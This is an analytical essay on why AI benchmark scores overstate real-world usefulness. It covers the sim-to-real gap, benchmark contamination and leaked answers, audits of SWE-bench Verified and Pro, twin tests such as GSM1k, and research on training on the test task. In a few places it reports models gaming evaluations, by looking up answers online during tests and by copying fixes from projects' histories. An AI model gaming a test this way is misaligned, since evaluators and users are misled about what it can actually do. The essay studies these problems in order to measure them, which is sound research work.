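Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, observes that over the past year models have advanced enormously in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, while lawyers, architects and salespeople have seen much less change. Lee explains this unevenness with the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between how a robot performs in the simulation where it trained and how it performs in the physical world.

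The robotics company Figure trained a simulated robot to walk by rewarding movements that helped it get around. Figure says it gathered years' worth of simulated practice in a few hours, and that the resulting model worked on a real robot without changes. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way. When a robot walks, "the floor doesn't do anything", as Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Lee's colleague Kai Williams. But a hammer shifts in the hand, and a simulation has to reproduce all the forces and friction between the two. If it gets them slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that works only in the simulation. Ropes, balloons and half-full glasses of wine are harder still to simulate, and people and animals are the hardest.

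Training tends to exploit these errors. For any behavior π, the reward in simulation is the real reward plus an error:

R_sim(π) = R_real(π) + d(π)

Training selects behaviors with a high R_sim, so it favors those with a large d, which the simulation scores too highly. When environments are chosen by their benchmark gain, that gain overstates the gain in real work for the same reason.

Small errors can matter a great deal when a robot touches things. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) tested grippers that had learned in simulation to pick up objects. When the real table was 6 millimeters higher than expected, a rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7 percent of trials and triggered a safety stop in 53.3 percent. A slightly flexible gripper, added only after training, lifted the object in 63.3 percent of trials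 and triggered a safety stop in 16.7 percent. This result supports Lee's point about contact, though it also shows that better hardware can make up for an imperfect simulation.

Lee's own illustration is less convincing. It is a 2017 clip of a simulated hand, trained purely by trial and error, gripping a hammer awkwardly. Because the hand is simulated, the awkwardness appeared before any transfer to the physical world. The clip shows that reward alone can produce a strange technique. The researchers got a better grip by adding human demonstrations.

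Lee argues that code and mathematics are like walking. Python has precise rules, so a program behaves in training much as it will for a customer. In mathematics, the language Lean lets a computer check whether a proof is valid, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that passes. Go is similar, since AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, became superhuman by playing against itself, and what it learned worked against people. But most office jobs involve dealing with other people and the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate.

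Reed goes further, arguing that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Programmers leave their actual work on GitHub, but for most jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. Training on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Even a perfect simulator couldn't supply the missing data if success depends on customers whose preferences nobody knows until they see the product. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds a related view called the "big world hypothesis". In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent must keep learning from its own experience.

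Tasks that are easy to simulate are often easy to verify, but not always. A sales negotiation is easy to score, since the customer either signs or doesn't, but a lab can't easily simulate the customer. A novel needs almost no simulation but is very hard to score. Amodei's remaining doubts are about verification. He says Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from tasks that a machine can check to tasks that it can't, but he acknowledges that this might not extend to writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery.

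One objection to Lee is that the range of things that can be simulated keeps growing. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many controllable virtual ones. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and then RL in simulation.

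Recent results in robotics may be a bigger problem for Lee. Less than three weeks after his article, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reported that language models held the top two places in its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots. Precision tasks had shown no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but in the next three months the leading system's odds of success on them rose 21-fold. If these models had little practice at manipulating objects, their success shows far more transfer than Lee or the contingent view would predict, but nobody outside the labs knows how much practice they had. Playground also says that robots are still slow and that most of the real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

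The most serious difficulty with this explanation is that models perform unevenly even where simulation is easy. Reed mentions models that lose at tic-tac-toe, which is easy to simulate perfectly. Sutskever's example of a model that alternates between two bugs comes from programming, where Lee thinks the gap is very small. An accurate simulation evidently isn't enough, because someone also has to choose to train models in it and reward the right things.

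### A rival to the critique, or its cause?

Lee disagrees with Sutskever and Karpathy about labs' motives. If he is right, labs concentrate on code and mathematics because training works there. But benchmarks are also simulations, and they cover the same easily reproduced part of the world. Scores would then rise faster than usefulness even if no lab was trying to raise them.

This explanation accounts for most of what the critics describe. It doesn't need their premise that labs choose environments by how much they raise benchmark scores, but it still needs the premise that learning stays mostly local to the trained tasks. It can't explain why a lab trains on some easily simulated tasks and ignores others, which Karpathy's later point about what labs care about explains better. Most plausibly, the difficulty of simulating tasks limits what labs can train well, and labs choose within those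 limits based on revenue and reputation.

If labs are chasing scores, they could start fixing the problem now by choosing better environments. But if Lee is right, most professions have few good environments to choose from, and companies will have to learn from human demonstrations or from models doing real work, which is slower and more expensive.

The four accounts overlap most on correlations, since under all of them scores on popular benchmarks should rise together. They differ more on transfer and on performance in use. In the table below, "fresh tests" are tests whose items were created after the model was trained.

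| Account | Fresh tests | Transfer | Correlations among scores | Performance in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs train on test-shaped tasks | Scores hold up if the format is familiar and drop if it isn't | Mostly to neighboring tasks | High among popular benchmarks, lower with tests that no lab prepared for | Lags behind scores, most of all where work looks least like a test |
| Better environments teach working habits | Scores hold up in new formats if the training was varied and realistic | Broad after realistic training, weak after crude training | High, even with tests that no lab prepared for | Catches up with scores as environments improve |
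| Labs buy separate skills | Scores hold up for skills that the lab paid for | Little | High while labs invest in everything at once, lower where their priorities differ | Good in the jobs a lab has paid to cover, poor in the rest |
| Labs can train only what they can simulate | Scores hold up where training reproduced the task accurately | From simulation to real work in code and mathematics, but little to work that depends on people | High among code, mathematics and games, lower with work that depends on people | Close to scores in code and mathematics, well below them in law or sales |

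## Contamination: when the answers were available to the model

In all four accounts, a high score reflects something the model can do, even if only on tasks like those in the test. A simpler possibility is that the model had access to the answers. Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers appear in the model's training data or in material the model can look up during the test. It can happen without anyone intending to cheat.

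### How test items reach a model

SWE-bench draws its items from open-source projects, and many developers train models on those projects' code. The human fix for an item is in the project's later code, and the release notes may describe it. Benchmarks built from exams and textbooks have a similar problem, because other websites copy the material. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model's training data contained a large fraction of the images in one such benchmark, MMMU-Pro, mainly through textbooks, homework-help sites and document crawls. The company could not work out how much this had raised the model's score, so it left the score out.

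Filters catch only some of these copies. CharXiv is a benchmark of questions about charts in research papers. Anthropic filtered the benchmark's images out of its training data but still found most of the question-and-answer pairs there as text. Models have also looked up answers online during tests. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that scores dropped sharply once evaluators restricted access.

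### How to detect it

Developers can search their own training data, but outsiders have to infer contamination from what a model does. One method is to test recall. A model that can reproduce a test item's solution word for word from a brief hint has almost certainly met the text before. Researchers can also measure familiarity directly, because a language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. For a text of c characters with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, they compute:

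(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a value closer to zero means the exact wording is more predictable to the model. Dividing by the number of characters makes values comparable between models that split text into different tokens. Recall is good evidence of exposure, but a model that can recite a question might have been able to answer it without having seen it.

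Another method compares scores by date, since a model can't have memorized a problem that appeared after its training data ended. The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench records when each problem came out for this reason. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the model's training cutoff. Mythos Preview scored 97.6 percent, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 42.3 percent. Leaked solutions can't explain that result. A low score on newer problems would be harder to interpret, because the problems might be more difficult.

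Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), compared models' performance on the items in two older coding benchmarks that most and least resembled pretraining data, and found gaps of 32 to 62.5 percent. Leaks may explain part of these gaps, but difficulty may also contribute, because problems with many near-copies on the internet are probably easier.

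In a twin test, researchers control for difficulty by writing new items that match the old ones as closely as possible. They keep the new items private and compare scores on the two sets. If the two sets are equally hard, the drop in score on the new set is an estimate of how much the old score was inflated.

### GSM1k and later twin tests

GSM8k is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a similar set called GSM1k at the data company Scale AI. Annotators looked at three GSM8k problems of a given difficulty and wrote a new one with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems,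 1,375 passed all the checks, and the team kept 1,205 of those to match the sizes of GSM8k's answers.

GSM1k closely matched GSM8k. People shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.83 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both.

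Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test, though the developers may instead have filtered the training data more carefully. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

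Zhang and colleagues also measured how predictable GSM8k's wording was to each model. Drops tended to be larger where the wording was more predictable, but the relationship was loose. The wording was highly predictable to the Llemma models, yet they had almost no drop. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a model trained with reinforcement learning, had one of the largest drops although the wording was relatively unpredictable to it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8k's solutions reached it through the reward model that scored its reasoning steps, without the model ever seeing the problems. They also suggest that developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it, so a drop on a twin test can reflect more than leaked items.

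Later work has mostly found small effects in stronger models. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares original GSM8k questions with versions with the numbers changed. Logic errors rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 for Mistral 7B, but by only about 1 for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B. They fell by 2 points for two other small models. Differences of one or two points mean little here, because on a test the size of GSM1k, a score of 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

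*DCR* (2025) gives a much larger estimate. It assigns Qwen2.5-7B a contamination level of 36.1 percent on GSM8k and reduces the model's accuracy in proportion:

59.5 × (1 − 0.361) ≈ 38.0

That discount takes away more than 21 points, while changing the numbers took away about one. The discount assumes that contamination produces undeserved correct answers at a fixed rate, which Llemma's results contradict. Changing the numbers is the more direct test, but it probably misses some contamination, since a model that had memorized the steps of a solution could apply them to new numbers.

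More recently, Anthropic rewrote 100 CharXiv questions, for example asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Most of the original answers were in Anthropic's training data, yet Mythos Preview scored higher on the rewritten questions, as did models from Google and OpenAI. A test of 100 questions could easily miss a contamination effect of a few points, but it would have shown a large one.

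### Two separate faults in SWE-bench Verified

For coding, the main evidence is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of a benchmark the company had assembled itself. In 2024 it hired engineers to review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers reviewing each, and kept the 500 that seemed sound. On February 23, 2026, it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on those 500 problems and advised other developers to do the same. It gave two reasons, one that would raise scores and one that would lower them.

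One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests rejected correct solutions that did not use a particular implementation. One test for the program Pylint, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the task did not describe. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered the three that the original programmer had fixed together. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

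The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that a strong model had already failed to solve. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 percent of the full benchmark, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the solution and up to 15 turns to vary its approach. One judge model graded how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then read through the strongest cases it published.

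All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a bug in Django from part of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and the corrected line of code from only the task's identification number. These examples show that models from three companies had been exposed to some of the problems or their fixes, but not how much this raised their scores. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI did not publish its findings for each task, which would have let others work that out.

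The two faults also interact, because a leaked answer helps most when an unfair test checks for something the task left out. For example, a Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the task included a correct guess that the parameter was added around version 4.1. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

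Suppose a model can correctly solve 80 out of 100 problems, but the tests for 10 of those 80 reject its solutions. It scores 70. If it has memorized what the tests require for six of those 10, it scores 76. That is closer to its real ability, but an equally capable model without that memorization still scores 70 and looks worse.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so it failed about 30 problems. It must therefore have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. The model may have been good at guessing unstated requirements, or the engineers may have been too pessimistic. It may also have memorized some of the harder problems, which Anthropic says is consistent with its results.

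### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. According to Scale Labs, it has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. The public tasks come from projects with strong copyleft licenses, which are meant to deter companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from 18 private codebases. In February, OpenAI had found that models sometimes recalled the public tasks, but less often than those in SWE-bench Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

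The recommendation lasted five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated each one by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and put the number at 249. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the real number may be higher.

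The faults again distort scores in both directions. Some tests were too strict. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. Other tests were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of all the public tasks, while the agents put it at 4.1 percent. The best pass rate rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months, and leniency helps explain how it could get that high with so many broken tasks.

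OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because of broken tasks rather than leaks, though leaks had also turned up. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5, in April, included a footnote about memorization beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score. In June, according to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. After the firm replaced it with a different test, GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8.

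OpenAI has not named a successor, and SWE-bench Pro remains in use, but how hard it looks depends on whose scores one reads. Scale's own leaderboard runs models in a standard setup. As of September 14, 2026, according to the vendor Morph, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led that leaderboard with 61.5 percent on the public tasks and 51.5 percent on the private ones. The highest score in a collection of companies' own figures was 89.9 percent, for Claude Opus 5.5.

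### What leaked answers can and cannot explain

Anthropic has tried to measure how much memorization contributes to scores on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version. A Claude model compared each solution with the human fix and estimated the probability that it was memorized, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every problem on which it suspected any of the models of memorization. At its reference setting, this removed 8 to 15 percent of each benchmark. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on the full Verified benchmark and 24.4 on the full Pro benchmark, and removing the suspect problems reduced its lead by at most 3.5 points.

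The company used its own model to check its own results, and the method looks mainly for copied text. It might well miss a model that had memorized only the name of a required parameter, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done. Still, memorization would have to be several times as common as the check suggests to explain the whole lead on Pro.

Fresh tests avoid contamination, but a low score on one doesn't prove that older scores were inflated. Pigott (2026) had working engineers write 100 new tasks for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* and kept 76 of them private. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3 percent, more than 22 points below its reported score on SWE-bench Pro. However, Pigott chose tasks that current models found difficult and gave partial credit, so the two scores aren't comparable. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, and its best result is 38.8 percent,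 but it has only ten tasks and nobody matched them to an older benchmark. The private tasks in a comparison have to be as hard as the public ones, and meeting that requirement made GSM1k laborious to build.

Even a perfectly matched twin would leave the critics' main claim untouched. As a simplification, split a model's score on a public benchmark into three parts: A for general ability, P for the gain from practicing the kind of task the test uses, and L for the gain from leaked items. The twin has new items of the same kind, so practice helps on it just as much:

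Public score = A + P + L

Twin score = A + P

Difference = L

Practice with a benchmark's format raises a model's scores on both the original problems and newly written ones in the same format, so it cancels out when the two scores are compared. A small difference shows that leaked answers added little, but practice could account for anything from none to most of the score. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 new tasks in SWE-bench's format and copies nothing. Newly written problems in that format would confirm the high score, but the score might still be a poor guide to how the model does in another format, or to whether a project's maintainers would accept its code. Measuring the gain from practice requires a different kind of task, not just new items.

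## Practicing the kind of task a test uses

Test-task training means training a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses, without exposing it to the benchmark's own items. The idea comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), which defines "training on the test task" as any practice that uses knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. The paper doesn't consider this cheating and starts from the premise that it is acceptable or at least unavoidable.

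These examples of practicing test tasks come from pretraining, and some are more deliberate than others. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 mixed instructions and answers into the ordinary text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The teams behind Gemma and Llama 3 tried different data mixtures and used benchmark scores to choose among them. This selection favors data that resembles the test, even if nobody writes test-like examples.

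*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that makes this selection explicit. It ranks a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a small classifier to recognize the top 10 percent, and runs the classifier over the whole pool. By default, it keeps the highest-scoring documents, up to a tenth of the pool's tokens. Karpathy suspects that labs build RL environments similar to benchmark tasks, and this method openly does much the same with pretraining text.

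Checks for copied test items can't detect practice on the same kind of task. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes an unusually careful check, which compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. It looks for identical stretches of text, then for near-duplicates, and finally for tasks that mean the same thing in different words. A training task about repairing a damaged archive would probably pass even if a benchmark item is about repairing a damaged database. A check strict enough to reject it would have to reject nearly every terminal task.

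Writing new items of the same kind doesn't help either, since practice raises scores on old and new items alike. So Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model the same practice and looked at how much the models still differed.

### What happened to the newer models' lead

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The researchers divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, because developers' reports began to mention test-like pretraining data around then. Moving the dividing line by a few months made little difference.

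Newer models often use more computing, which would raise their scores anyway. To allow for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's pretraining compute C as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Below the threshold c, extra compute doesn't raise accuracy, and above it accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models that used the same amount of compute. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

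They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics examples from two public collections. Three passes through the data took very little computing compared with pretraining. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was small and no longer statistically significant on either benchmark. Some of the older models had risen by tens of points from the level of random guessing, while the newer ones had gained comparatively little.

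One explanation is that the newer models had already done this kind of practice. To test it, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each older model on the task data. These copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones, so practice can produce a gap of that size. The lead disappeared again after both groups received a further round of the same training.

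Leaked questions could also have explained the newer models' lead on MMLU, so the researchers compared question formats. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually use a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees a list of options. The evaluator checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the four options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. When the researchers switched MMLU to the cloze format, the lead there disappeared. A model that had memorized the answers should do better in both formats, so the newer models' lead seems to have come from being better at multiple choice, not from knowing more.

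This argument is strong for MMLU but weaker for GSM8K, which has no list of options to remove. The fine-tuning may also have taught different things for the two tests. Multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks can't contain much of the knowledge that MMLU covers, so a model that gains from them has mostly learned how to answer such questions. But 600,000 mathematics examples could teach a model a lot of mathematics. If the newer models did better on GSM8K because they had learned more mathematics, fine-tuning could have closed the gap by teaching it to the older models too. That would still count as training on the test task under the broad definition, but it would be odd to call the newer models' lead an illusion.

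The result is also compatible with real progress. The comparison holds compute fixed, so it doesn't imply that larger models are no better than small ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times its size, used a similar amount of pretraining compute, and is much more expensive to run. Still, the adjustment shrank the apparent progress since November 2023, measured by how much the best scores at each level of compute had improved, to about a sixth of its original size.

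Practice also affected how suddenly abilities seemed to appear. Without fine-tuning, the older models scored no better than chance on MMLU until pretraining reached about 10²² arithmetic operations, and then improved quickly. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one-seventeenth as many. Some small models evidently had usable knowledge that didn't show in their scores until they learned the test's format.

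The 19-point figure on GSM8K is the most useful number for critics of benchmark-modeled environments. Even the worst-affected models lost no more than 8 points on GSM1k, the benchmark's twin. The two studies used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but practice looks like the larger influence. However, all of these were base models, and none of the practice was reinforcement learning in an environment.

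### When equal practice reverses a ranking

Suppose two models, X and Y, take the same benchmark. As in the earlier discussion of twin tests, assume that no items have leaked and that each score is the sum of general ability, A, and the gain from practice, P. Suppose also that practice has diminishing returns and adds at most 22 points.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (A) | 50 | 58 |
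| Gain from practice before release (P) | 20 | 6 |
| Score as released | 70 | 64 |
| Score after a little shared practice | 70.5 | 68 |
| Score after enough shared practice | 72 | 80 |

Suppose model X leads model Y by 6 points at release because X's developer prepared it thoroughly. A twin test would confirm the lead. An evaluator then trains both models on the same task data, which can raise a model's score by at most 22 points, including any gains from its developer's preparation. A little training closes a quarter of each model's remaining distance to that limit, adding 0.5 points to X and 4 to Y, so X still leads by 2.5. With enough training, both reach the limit and Y leads by 8 points, the difference in their general ability.

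Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stress that models generally need a lot of fine-tuning before the comparison is fair. If an evaluator stops early, the comparison will still favor the developer who prepared most. The example also assumes that both models gain the same amount from practice in the end, which may not be true of real models. If Y learns faster or can improve further, its final score partly measures how well it learns.

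Giving the 56 models equal practice changed their ranks by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K (at most 21) and 4.8 on MMLU (at most 16). Before this practice, the Qwen 1.5 family beat both Llama 2 and Pythia, and no Pythia model did better than chance. Afterwards, the scores of all three families fell close to the same line when plotted against compute.

### Train-before-test

If unequal preparation distorts rankings, removing it should make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks covering language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training examples, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

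They measured agreement between two benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The average τ was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after equal practice. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put 24 percent of model pairs in opposite orders before practice and 12 percent after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately before practice, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

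At least some of the unevenness in models' results across tests reflects how well each model had been prepared for each test. The researchers have some evidence that fine-tuning doesn't create the agreement by making all the models alike. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well each base model predicted text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. The resulting ranking was close to the models' ranking on the benchmarks after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For models that had already been trained to follow instructions, though, the average τ was only 0.51.

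Guanhua Zhang and colleagues say their method measures a model's "potential", meaning what it can achieve after adaptation. They don't want it to replace ordinary testing, which shows whether a model is ready to use as it is. They also acknowledge that fine-tuning adds to the cost of evaluation, that many recent benchmarks have no training examples, and that some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

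These problems are worst for the RL environments that are most disputed. Training a model on a hundred thousand multiple-choice questions takes little compute, but Reflection AI's reinforcement learning took more than 100 million attempts, and an evaluator can hardly repeat that for every model in a comparison. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also warn that correcting for practice on a company's proprietary task data could be difficult, and most commercial environments would count as such data.

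### Equal practice without a training set

Another weakness of equal practice is that its result can depend heavily on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection.

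Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one problem with a known answer. The model first practices on that problem until it has learned the form of the task. It then tries each of the benchmark's questions several times without being given the answers. The training treats the most common final answer to each question as correct and rewards the attempts that reached it. This works only if the model's most common answer is usually correct, which is why the model practices on the one problem first.

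Practicing on a test's own questions raises a concern about contamination, although the model receives only the answer to the one starting problem. Wang and Heckel also split MATH500 in half, trained on one half and tested on the other. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions.

They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math, a base model, and to a range of models that other teams had made from it by fine-tuning or RL. According to those teams' published figures, the 7-billion-parameter versions led the base model by an average of 27 points, though part of that lead may come from differences in how the teams ran their tests. After every model had the same practice, the lead nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the models made from it. Only the versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the worked solutions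 of a much stronger model, kept a consistent advantage.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. They show that the base model could reach similar scores with very little additional training. But their method is itself reinforcement learning (RL), so we would expect the same result if RL quickly improved reasoning in every model that received it. To decide between these explanations, we need to know what the base model could do before any RL.

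In the same paper, a lack of practice hid a useful ability. Base models at first did badly on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark of real hospital cases in which the model must reach a diagnosis from the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans. After practice, their accuracy was comparable to that of human doctors.

### When a held-out split has nothing left to measure

A benchmark that comes with its own training examples seems to offer protection against all this. Developers train on one part, the training split, and report scores on the other, the test split. Chen and colleagues examined how much this protection is worth for reinforcement learning in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025). They trained models on the training split, trained others directly on the test split, and compared their scores on the test split. They call the difference the Oracle Performance Gap, because a model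 that has practiced on the exam itself is like an oracle that knows the questions in advance:

Oracle Performance Gap = test score after training on the test split − test score after training on the training split

Chen and colleagues found that RL on the training split brought models to nearly the same scores as RL on the test split, though one would expect training on the test questions themselves to give a large advantage.

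Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 50 percent on a benchmark's test split before training, 78 percent after training on the training split, and 79 percent after training on the test split itself. The one-point gap suggests that what the model learned from the training split carries over almost completely to problems it hasn't seen. But the problems in the two splits come from the same source and share topics, phrasing and level of difficulty, so a high test score doesn't show whether the model learned general methods or habits that suit only this source. The test is also of little use for ranking training methods once they all score close to what training on the test itself would achieve.

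The gap may also be small partly because training on the test split with reinforcement learning gives less of an advantage than the word "oracle" suggests. Reinforcement learning never shows the model the answer to a test question, so it is a slow way to memorize anything. Even if this explains part of the small gap, it doesn't make the test split any better at distinguishing general methods from local habits.

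Chen and colleagues therefore ran stress tests that the standard split leaves out. They changed the distribution of problems, varied the difficulty, and posed counterfactual problems, which alter a familiar premise so that the usual reasoning leads to a wrong answer. Models with strong benchmark scores had trouble with all of these changes. This supports the critics' claim that what a model learns applies mainly to tasks like those it practiced, at least for the kinds of problems and RL methods the paper covers. The weak results on harder problems are the weakest evidence, since any student does worse on a harder exam. Failure on a counterfactual problem is stronger evidence if the problem is no harder than the original, because then the model must have relied on something that was true only of the problems it had practiced.

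They recommend that benchmarks be difficult enough, balance different kinds of problems, and test performance on problems unlike those in training. Such a benchmark would be harder to prepare for with a single type of environment, though a determined developer could build several.

### Hardt's case for keeping benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote both of the Max Planck studies of equal practice, agrees with much of the criticism of benchmarks. The abstract of his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025), lists critics' complaints, including that researchers overfit to benchmarks and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. An essay of the same title on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems website follows a similar list with "All of this is true."

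Hardt nevertheless thinks that benchmarks have driven the field's progress, and that researchers should find out why. His explanation is that models tend to keep their rankings from one dataset to another even when their scores change. In the 2010s, the models that did best on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, also tended to do best on other collections, though their accuracy differed. But those models had all trained on the same data. Language models train on whatever their developers choose, so a worse model may outrank a better one because it "crammed better for the test". To correct for this, Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same data before comparing them.

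Hardt still believed in October 2026 that benchmarks were fundamentally broken but fixable, according to the introduction to his interview in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*. Karpathy responded to the same problem by losing trust in benchmarks. The two disagree partly about what benchmarks are for. Hardt wants a benchmark to show which of two models is better, and it can do this if both have had equal practice. It still can't show whether either model is good enough for a particular job, which is what most customers want to know.

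### When practice is fair

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare test-task training to preparing for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at an altitude of 2,340 meters. Runners who had trained at altitude at home had an advantage. After much debate, the organizers allowed altitude training for everyone, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train.

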